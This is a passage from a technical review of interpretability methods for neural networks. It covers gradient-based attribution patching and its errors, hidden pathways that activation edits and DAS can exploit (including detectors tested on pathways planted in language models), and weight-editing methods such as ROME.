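| 3 | 0.0452 | −0.271 |
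| 4.5 and 1.5 | 0.0800 | −0.480 |
| 5, 3 and 1 | 0.0828 | −0.497 |

Each point needs its own forward and backward pass. If only one unit moves at a time, each unit also needs its own series of points, which can take more computation than patching that unit once. Moving all units together takes less computation, but the slope for one unit then depends on the partial changes in the others.

Averaging gradients along a path can still save computation when measuring how strongly every unit in one layer affects every unit in the next. Apollo Research's *Interpretability* defends the method for this purpose. One estimate in the discussion under the post is that ablation takes $d^2$ forward passes for layers of $d$ units, while averaging takes about $d$ times the number of points. The post doesn't settle which baseline the path should start from. Candidates include zero and the average activation,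 but a layer's average activation generally differs from what the layer computes from the previous layer's average. Patching takes the other end of the path from a second input, so the choice of that input matters instead.

### Components that the estimate misses

Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with measured patching on Pythia language models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They found two common ways that attribution patching can miss an important component.

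One is saturation inside attention. An attention head compares a "query" from one token with "keys" from the others and passes the results through a softmax, which sets how much information the token takes from each. When only one key varies, the softmax is a sigmoid, so the gradient fails as in the example above. They fix this by recomputing the softmax with the replaced query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

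The other problem is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% changes it to −0.99 and the total to 0.01, a tenth of its true value. To reduce such cancellation, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer. They call the method with both remedies AtP\*.

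They scored methods by the number of forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Patching the top candidates exposes false alarms but not missed components. Plain attribution patching did better than every gradient-free alternative, and AtP\* improved on it. Blocking layers helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellations tend to be specific to a prompt. They also patched random subsets of the remaining components to derive an upper bound on the effect of any one of them.

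This score depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't show how close the estimated effects are to the measured ones. Kramár and colleagues also studied small components, such as single neurons and parts of attention heads. They expected gradient estimates to be worse for whole layers, where a replacement is a larger change.

### Replacing the gradient with relevance rules

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested these larger components. Its method, relevance patching, keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). The LRP rules for transformers treat several non-linear parts as constants during the backward pass: the attention weights, the divisor that normalises each layer's input, and the gates in the activation functions. The method still needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

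The test used indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna". The second prompt in each pair swaps the names. On 100 prompt pairs and eight models, relevance patching correlated better with measured patching than attribution patching did. The difference was especially large for the outputs of MLPs (the fully connected layers between attention layers) and for the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output). For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the Pearson correlation with measured patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching.

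The correlation of 0.956 would be the same if every estimate were doubled, so it does not show that the estimates are the right size. Holding the attention weights constant also removes any effect that a component has by changing where later heads attend, an effect that Kramár and colleagues' first remedy tries to recover. The large gain on one sentence type may not carry over to tasks that depend more on this effect.

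### Errors across models and tasks

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the size of the errors on 14 combinations of model and task. With $\delta = \tilde h - h$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, they write the true effect as

$$\Delta = \nabla L \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\, \delta + \text{remainder}.$$

Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing a component's activation using only the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. A proposed correction adds the second-order term, which takes one more backward pass per component. A multi-step version splits the replacement into smaller steps and corrects the estimate for each one.

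For the sigmoid at 6, the second term is −0.044, which brings the estimate only to −0.059. Making the change in three smaller moves brings it to −0.449. The ratio of the second term to the first can still warn of a bad estimate. Zhang and Wang suggest distrusting an estimate when this ratio exceeds about 0.3, and here it is 3.

The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of measured effects, for the five attention heads or other components with the largest measured effects. In the "later year" task, a model must complete a span of years with a plausible end date.

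| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five-step correction | Slope averaged over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, later year | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
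| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

The error depends at least as much on the task as on the model. A single correction more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M, where the replacements were too large for the correction to work. Zhang and Wang did not run the path average on the 8-billion-parameter model because it would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task.

Path averaging and the multi-step correction should both approach the measured effect as the number of steps grows, but for factual recall on Gemma they stop at almost the same error, about 41%. On Pythia's name task, averaging over 35 points instead of ten did not reduce the error either. Something other than curvature therefore probably causes some of the remaining error.

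Most of the curvature that matters lies further along in the network. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of a neuron's activation function had almost no correlation with the curvature of the final output, and that correcting the estimate with the activation function's curvature alone produced errors above 750%. This suggests that correcting for the nearest non-linearity, as AtP\* does for attention, can't fix every error. Zhang and Wang left AtP\* out of their comparison because it works on different components.

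Estimates can also rank effects well but get their sizes wrong. Kendall's rank correlation between estimated and measured patching effects ranged from 0.35 on Pythia-410M to 0.72 on Gemma's factual task, where estimates of the largest effects were still off by 52%. In GPT-2, the head with the 7th-largest measured effect ranked 27th in the estimates, and the correction moved it to 12th.

Edge attribution patching (Syed, Rager and Conmy) scores the connections between components rather than the components themselves. It multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. A version with Integrated Gradients averages this gradient along a path on which all the components change together. Researchers use the scores to select a circuit, a small part of the network meant to reproduce a behaviour. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller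 et al., 2025) compares methods by how faithful their circuits are.

A method that does well at finding circuits may not accurately estimate the effects of single components. Zhang and Wang tested GIM, a method aimed at improving circuit scores, on 13 tasks. On 12 of them, it was significantly worse than plain attribution patching at estimating the effects of individual components. For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that relevance patching gave circuits about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients, with less computation.

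### Attribution graphs on a replacement model

An attribution graph traces how hidden features influence one another across many layers. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (*DifFRACT*, 2026) built such graphs for FLUX.1 schnell, a transformer that generates images from text. They first replaced each MLP in the layers they studied with a transcoder, a wider network trained to give the same output with only a few active units. These units, called features, are usually easier to interpret than the MLP's original units.

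The replacement model fixes the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for one input and adds back the transcoders' errors, so it gives the same output as the original model on that input. If the set of active features is also fixed, the replacement model is linear, so the contributions to a chosen feature add up exactly and a gradient gives them without approximation error.

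This exactness applies only to the replacement model. Mazur and colleagues therefore took the 30 most influential features in each of 86 graphs, removed them one at a time from the original network and measured the change in the other 29. The Spearman correlation between predicted influence and measured change averaged 0.68 for graphs that explain image features and 0.55 for those that explain text features. Correlations for individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found a correlation of 0.72 in a similar test on a language model.

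The graphs are thus a fair guide to which features influence each other, but the test compares absolute values, so a graph could get the sign of an influence wrong without lowering the correlation. The 86 graphs also came from the team's own case studies. For image features, the named features accounted for only 46% of the quantity that the graph explains, while error terms accounted for 30%.

Another experiment tested whether the graphs help to choose an intervention. When the prompt is "white stop sign", the generator tends to paint the sign red. Mazur and colleagues strongly suppressed a feature for red together with three others. The images had the requested colour 82.1% of the time when the three were picked from a graph, and 76.7% of the time when they were the features most often active alongside the red one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Suppressing the features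 picked from a graph destroyed the object in 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for the other set.

### A gradient spike in a hand-built network

Nobody knows the mechanism of a trained network well enough to say exactly why a gradient estimate went wrong. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand. Each network detects one chemical motif in a molecule by passing messages between neighbouring atoms. The output is capped at 1, so the gradient at the complete molecule can be zero. Plain gradient methods then fail for the same reason they fail at the flat end of the sigmoid.

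Integrated Gradients on the inputs did much better, but for one motif it misranked atoms in about 15% of molecules. In one of them, a carbon atom outside the motif received more credit than two atoms inside it. That carbon atom's credit came from a spike in the gradient near the end of the path, when all inputs had reached about 96% to 98% of their full values.

Matuszek and colleagues traced the spike to a unit that checks whether a nitrogen atom has at least four carbon neighbours. Each message multiplies a number from the sender, one from the receiver and one from the bond. If all inputs are scaled by $\alpha$, each message is $\alpha^3$ and the unit computes

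$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3).$$

It stays off until $\alpha$ is about 0.91. After that, a small increase $\varepsilon$ in the outside carbon's input raises $c$ by $\alpha^2\varepsilon$. The increase passes through three more units to the output, which has not yet reached its cap. Integrated Gradients adds the resulting slope to the atom's credit.

Matuszek and colleagues count this as an error because the network detects the motif with or without that carbon. But the carbon does affect how the network detects it. With four carbon neighbours, the network uses the unit above. With three, that unit is off and a separate part of the network, built for this case, detects the motif instead. Crediting the carbon therefore misrepresents its effect on the output, but less clearly misrepresents its role in the computation that produced the clean prediction.

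In a second motif, changing only the outside atom from zero to its full value never changes the output, yet Integrated Gradients still gives the atom credit. This happens because the path scales all the atoms together and passes through partial inputs on which the extra signal affects the output. A path that moved only this atom would correctly give it zero credit. Versions of attribution patching that move all the components together to save computation could have the same problem. The hand-built networks are proof that such errors can occur, but not evidence of how common they are in trained networks.

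### Patching as the reference

An estimate that matches measured patching correctly predicts what a particular replacement does to the output, but it can still understate a component's role in the clean prediction. Kramár and colleagues point out that later components may compensate for a replaced one, so its measured effect is small even if it contributed a lot directly. Averaging over many prompts can also hide a component that matters for only one of them.

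The effects of replacing components one at a time also don't always sum to the effect of replacing them together. Zhang and Wang's expansion has a term $\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$ for each pair of components replaced together, which is absent when only one of the two is replaced.

Finally, a patched network may be in a state that no input produces, even though each value comes from a real run. In the two-unit network, replacing $h_2 = 0$ with its value of 1 from the input (1, 0) gives the hidden values (1, 1) and an output of 2. If both inputs must lie between 0 and 1, no input produces those hidden values or any output above 1. The gradient estimate of this replacement's effect is still exact.

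## Edits to hidden states and the routes they open

Researchers often edit hidden states to find out what a network stores in them. If replacing part of a state changes the answer as expected, they usually conclude that that part holds the relevant information. But if no input produces the edited state, the expected answer may come from units that play no part in the normal computation.

### Patching, steering and learned directions

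Activation patching copies a hidden value from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the target) and needs no gradients.

Mean-difference steering doesn't need them either. A researcher averages the hidden states for two kinds of input, A and B, and adds the difference to the state $h$ of a new input:

$$\hat h = h + \alpha\,(\mu_A - \mu_B).$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two averages, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The aim is to make the network treat an input of kind B as one of kind A.

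Networks often spread a feature over many units, so copying units one at a time can miss it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, looks for a direction $v$ of length 1 in the space of activations and copies only the part of the state that lies along it:

$$\hat h = h_{\text{target}} + \big(v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h_{\text{target}}\big)\,v.$$

DAS finds $v$ by gradient descent while keeping the network's weights fixed. Each training example has two inputs and the answer the network should give if the feature changed to its value in the source. Training adjusts $v$ to make that answer more likely. Other versions learn several directions at once. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new input pairs for which the edit produces the expected answer.

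This training objective depends only on the output. Like the mask optimisers that raise the insertion score, DAS can therefore learn any edit that gives the right answer, whichever hidden units produce it.

### States outside the natural range

Even copying a single coordinate can produce an unnatural state. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a class whose hidden states fill a disc of radius $r$. If the source is at $(r, 0)$ and the target at $(0, r)$, measured from the centre, copying the source's first coordinate into the target gives $(r, r)$. This point is outside the disc, at a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre.

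They also prove more generally that every possible coordinate patch stays inside a set only if the set contains all combinations of its coordinates' values. Among convex sets, only boxes aligned with the axes meet this condition, so some patches must leave any other convex set. The theorem doesn't specify how many patches leave or how far they go.

Grant and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by comparing edited and natural states for three methods. They used the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to test mean-difference steering and to test sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a hidden state from a small number of learned features. They used another Llama-based model to test Boundless DAS, which also learns how many dimensions to replace.

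Grant and colleagues measured the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that one set of points must move to match another. For all three methods, the edited states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other. They stress that this does not by itself invalidate the methods or the findings from them.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

A departure from the natural states is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it. The simplest case is a change $v$ in the null space of the next weight matrix $W$, which means that $Wv = 0$. Then

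$$W(h + v) = Wh,$$

and everything after this multiplication stays the same. More generally, a change is harmless in this sense if it has no effect on the output of whatever part of the network the claim is about. It may still matter for a claim about individual steps inside that part.

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it can undermine the claim, for instance by activating a hidden pathway. This is a unit, direction or small circuit that is inactive on natural states but affects the output after an edit. Their example has four inputs $a, b, c, d$ and three units:

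$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5),\\
u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b - 0.5),\\
u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - c - d).
\end{aligned}$$

The score is the sum of the units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. Steering adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the states of class B.

| State | $(a, b, c, d)$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
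|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering changes the classification of both B states to A. In case 1, the whole score comes from $u_3$, which is off for every natural state, so we learn nothing from this success about how the network recognises class A.

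As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. In case 1 this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which lowers the score to 0, so the edit no longer works. But the same correction also makes the edit fail in case 2, where the only active unit was one that class A normally uses. So if an edit stops working after the correction, that does not prove that a hidden unit produced the original answer.

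An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a third class, C, wins when a context value is above a threshold. The threshold is 1.25 for natural states but 0.75 after the case 1 edit, so a test that used only context values below 0.75 would not detect the change. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change and point out that checking every possible context is infeasible.

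Plain patching can take a wrong route too. Consider the output

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4,$$

in a network where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal on every natural input. They always cancel, so the answer depends only on $h_3$ and $h_4$. A target state of (1, 1, 1, 1) gives $y = 1$ and a source state of (3, 3, −1, −1) gives $y = -1$. Copying only $h_2$ from the source gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and $y = -1$. The output matches the source exactly, although $h_2$ has no net effect on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues consider such perfect cancellation unlikely in practical models.

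### A dispute about learned directions

Two years before Grant's team, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that DAS can find directions with this problem. Their toy network turns a number $x$ into the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and computes

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

Here $h_1$ changes with the input but is disconnected from the output, and $h_2$ could change the output but is dormant, because it is 0 on every input. Only $h_3$ carries the signal from the input to the output.

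Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as if the edit had copied the input, even though $h_3$ keeps its old value. The edit picks up the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected unit, $h_1$, and changes the output through the dormant unit, $h_2$.

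For a realistic case, Makelov and colleagues used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and the two-name sentence-completion task from the previous section. Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which position holds the repeated name, and heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute little.

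Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on the hidden activations of that MLP and on the residual stream after the layer. They measured the percentage by which each edit reduced the correct name's lead over the repeated name. At 100% the lead is gone, and above 100% the repeated name is ahead on average.

| What the edit replaces | Reduction in lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
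| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Part of that direction that the next matrix can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Part of that direction in the matrix's null space | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying the whole MLP's activations slightly strengthens the correct answer, but copying one direction inside it removes almost half of that answer's lead. Neither of the direction's two parts has a similar effect when copied alone. This is consistent with one part being disconnected from the MLP's output and the other being nearly dormant. Many directions are disconnected, because the matrix after the MLP's hidden units reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions with no effect on the output.

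Makelov and colleagues do not reject DAS, and they consider the direction in the residual stream faithful. They also computed a direction there from the gradient of the later heads' attention scores, without optimising for the final answer, and it reduced the lead by 111.5%. They expect misleading directions to be common in MLPs between two parts of a network that communicate.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a faithful direction can also have a null-space part. They therefore see finding such a part as a discovery about the network's geometry, not a sign that the method failed.

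They illustrate this with $h_3$, which everyone accepts as the right unit in the toy network. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full change, so Makelov's comparison would seem to reject the correct answer.

This figure depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues define the comparison by the subspace the vector spans, which means rescaling the vector to length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the shortfall larger, but here it gives an output of 5, the full effect. The rescaled comparison isn't useful here either, because the misleading direction also passes it with an output of 5. In a network with a single output, every direction that affects the output has the same readable part after rescaling. The toy network therefore can't show whether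 the comparison works in GPT-2, where the readable part has hundreds of dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues themselves call the labels in the toy network artificial. Rotating the coordinates of its hidden layer makes the misleading direction play the role of $h_3$. They argue that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components, such as the MLP and the residual stream.

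Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They take an edit that flips only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, because they regularly see accuracies around 85% in other work. They point out that the lead can fall by half without changing behaviour, for example when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that consistently removes half the lead is important even if it rarely flips the answer. GPT-2's average lead is also large, with odds of about 33 to 1, so the edit has a larger effect than in Wu's example.

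Wu and colleagues' objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is more serious. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so Wu and colleagues expect the direction to overfit. The direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, so its success is weak evidence about how the model recalls facts.

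On the name task, the two teams' measurements largely agree. In Wu and colleagues' runs, DAS reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. It reached about 48% at the output of the layer's attention block, which supports the earlier account that attention heads add the position signal. The MLP direction is not where GPT-2 keeps this signal, whether or not we call that direction an illusion. But one weak effect in one MLP doesn't show how often successful edits are misleading.

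### Pathways planted in language models

Neither team had a real network in which it knew for certain which successful edits used the wrong route. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) could know this because they added hidden pathways to four pretrained language models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their preprint covers 928 configurations and 1,405,500 edits.

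The models did two tasks. In the gender task, a model continues a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the agreement task, it chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". An edit succeeds if the model gives the answer that fits the source sentence.

Each planted unit reads a direction $u$ in the input $\tilde x$ of a later MLP:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top \tilde x - b).$$

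Liu and Chen set the threshold $b$ slightly above the largest value of $u^\top \tilde x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore off on all those prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged. It turns on only if an edit pushes $u^\top \tilde x$ at the later layer above $b$. Exceeding $b$ by one natural standard deviation changes the difference between the two answers' scores by about 3, so the pathways are strong.

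They built four kinds of pathway, with 24 planted units in each configuration:

- Silent pathways consist of new units that write directly to the output.
- Hijacking pathways push an existing neuron that already affects the answer.
- Distributed pathways spread the same push over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 neurons and keep each one within the range of values it takes on benchmark prompts. Only the combination of values is unnatural.

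Switching off the planted pathways shows which edits depended on them. Liu and Chen count an edit as a wrong-mechanism success if it succeeds with the pathways on but the answer flips when they are off.

### Looking at the edited state or further downstream

An obvious way to find wrong-mechanism successes is to measure how far the edited state lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried the distance to the nearest natural state and the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest natural states (the local-PCA distance). They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one, where guessing would score 0.5.

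On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on every model. Wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to the natural states than genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. Across both tasks, neither distance scored above 0.62.

These distances were better at finding pathway-dependent edits when the comparison also included failed edits. They can pick out some unusual edits, but they can't identify which successful ones to distrust, which is what a researcher needs to know.

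Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, built a check for pernicious patches into a software library for reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The library flags a patch if the edited state is far from natural ones and the effect is large. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural states vary in each direction. In Liu and Chen's tests, this distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82 among successful edits. They did not test reward models, but the result is a reason not to rely on such a flag.

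Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at the layers after the edit. For each later MLP neuron, it records the range of values in natural runs that give the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. It then repeats the edited run while clamping every neuron to its range, and measures how much of the answer's lead disappears:

$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{lead before clamping} - \text{lead after clamping})}{\text{median lead in natural runs}}.$$

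If an edited run has a lead of 3, clamping lowers that lead to 1, and natural runs have a median lead of 4, the score is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. A null-space change that has no effect on later layers scores 0. A variant first moves each later layer's activations to the surface fitted through nearby natural activations and then clamps them, so the score can also reflect unusual combinations of activations.

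The table gives the AUROC among successful edits. "Visible" covers the silent, hijacking and distributed pathways, in which some unit leaves its natural range.

| Model and task | Local-PCA distance, all pathways | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
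| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.47–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.54–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.20–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Clamping works well on visible pathways, but the comparison is biased in its favour. Silent units have a natural range of zero, so clamping them to that range is almost the same as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen define the correct label. They treat the visible kinds of pathway as a sanity check and the in-range kind as the informative test. Clamping alone is unreliable on in-range pathways. Adding projection helps on the Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task, but on the gender task with GPT-2 and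 Qwen, clamping is close to guessing with or without projection.

The scores also vary more than the averages show. When Liu and Chen pooled all GPT-2 configurations for the gender task, the scores for visible pathways fell to between 0.68 and 0.77. Rerunning one configuration on different hardware changed some detectors' AUROC by up to 0.21.

### DAS with a shortcut available

Liu and Chen then trained DAS on models that already had pathways and counted how many of DAS's successes got more than half their lead from those pathways.

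| Model | Gender, visible pathways | Gender, in-range | Agreement, visible pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90–95% | 17% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% |

On the gender task, gradient descent nearly always used the visible shortcut instead of the model's own mechanism. On the agreement task, where Liu and Chen describe the natural signal as strong, GPT-2 mostly did not use the shortcut. DAS therefore doesn't always take a hidden route, but it often does when that route is easier. Because Liu and Chen made the routes strong, the percentages don't show how often DAS would find one in an ordinary model.

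A direction trained before the pathways were added can still activate them. When Liu and Chen applied such directions at up to four times their normal strength, visible pathways dominated 39–63% of the successes on the gender task with the Pythia models.

They also tried to block the genuine route by barring DAS from the 32 directions in which the edited layer's states vary most, and from the direction DAS had found on the unmodified model. On GPT-2's gender task, this restricted DAS still succeeded on 12–26% of examples with visible pathways, and every success ran mainly through a planted pathway. High accuracy in a restricted subspace is therefore poor evidence that the network keeps the feature there.

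### Penalties during the search

One remedy is to penalise unnatural activations while training the edit, much as the activation-matching losses for image masks do. Grant and colleagues penalise the distance between the edited state $\hat h$ and $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$, the average of natural states that have the intended feature values:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CL}} = \tfrac12\lVert \hat h - h_{\mathrm{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{\mathrm{CL}}).$$

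With Boundless DAS, giving this loss a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, training only on a version of the loss reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%, and the learned directions transferred better to classes absent from the training data.

This penalty acts on the edited state and reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence. Grant and colleagues note that it isn't guaranteed to remove hidden pathways. Another reason for caution is Liu and Chen's finding that edits that succeed through the wrong mechanism can lie closer to natural states than genuine successes do.

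Liu and Chen penalise the later layers instead. Their loss measures how far later MLP activations are from the subspace that natural activations occupy when the model gives the intended answer. They tested it on GPT-2 with visible pathways and the gender task:

| Search | Success without penalty | Success with penalty | Pathway-dominated without penalty | Pathway-dominated with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
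| Ordinary DAS | 94–98% | 87–89% | 98.5–100% | 4.5–4.7% |
| Restricted DAS | 34.5–66% | 17–41% | 100% | 92–100% |

For ordinary DAS, the penalty lowers accuracy only slightly, and nearly all successes then come through the model's own computation. For restricted DAS, it lowers the number of successes but hardly changes where they come from. The penalty evidently works when the search can still reach a route through the model's own computation. Liu and Chen have not tested it on the three larger models.

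### Successful edits in unmodified models

Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the original models to look for hidden routes that nobody had planted. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than one typical natural lead. For full patching, mean-difference steering and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen.

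Restricted DAS gave a similar result in Pythia-6.9B. It succeeded on 24–33% of examples, depending on the task, when only the direction of greatest variation and the original DAS direction were excluded. None of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that networks spread a genuine signal over many directions better than it fits the idea that edits often use hidden pathways.

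Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the agreement task, 49 of 154 successes of restricted DAS were suspicious when it excluded the direction of greatest variation, and 47 of 155 when it excluded the top four. On the gender task, 12–14% were suspicious. All these cases came from edits at the last token in layer 20. They involved normally active neurons that went beyond their usual range, not normally silent ones. Liu and Chen call them candidates because, without a planted pathway, no one can confirm that the model used the wrong mechanism. Later layers may also react to the clamping itself, which can make the dependence look larger than it is.

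The low rates elsewhere apply only to pathways that the test can detect. In models with planted pathways, the same criterion detected 80–94% of successes that used the wrong mechanism through a visible pathway, but at most 2.6% when the pathway was in-range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a route through attention or earlier tokens. In the two largest models, it covered only every second MLP layer after the edit.

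Planted pathways can show that a detector fails or that an optimiser will exploit a shortcut, but not how common such shortcuts are, because Liu and Chen chose the number, strength and form of the planted ones. The natural ranges also come from the same templated prompts that the edits use, so a neuron that looks out of range might take that value on ordinary text.

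## Edits to weights and the drift they leave in hidden states

An edit to a network's weights affects every later input, unlike an edit to a hidden state, which lasts for one run. Researchers edit weights to correct or update single facts in a language model without retraining it. They describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". An edit replaces the object, for instance with "Paris", but it may also change the hidden states for texts unrelated to the Space Needle.

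### Fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT

Fine-tuning takes the gradient of the loss $-\log P(\text{new object} \mid \text{prompt})$ with respect to the weights and moves them to reduce the loss. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, compared fine-tuning of a single layer with their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). On a question-answering test with GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, both methods produced the new answer more than 99% of the time.

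ROME is a locate-and-edit method, so it first chooses where to make the change. To find the place, Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's tokens and restored one clean hidden state at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject and later attention layers copy those facts to the end of the prompt.

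ROME treats the second weight matrix $W$ of one such MLP as a memory. The matrix's input at the subject's last token is the key $k$, and its output $Wk$ is the value. An edit has three steps:

1. Average the key over 50 short random texts that end with the subject, which gives $k_*$.
2. Replace the MLP's output at that token with a vector $z$, and use gradient descent to find the $z$ that makes the new answer likely. A second loss term keeps the model's continuation of "[subject] is a" close to the original. The result is $v_*$. The weights don't change in this step.
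3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$.

The last step has an exact formula:

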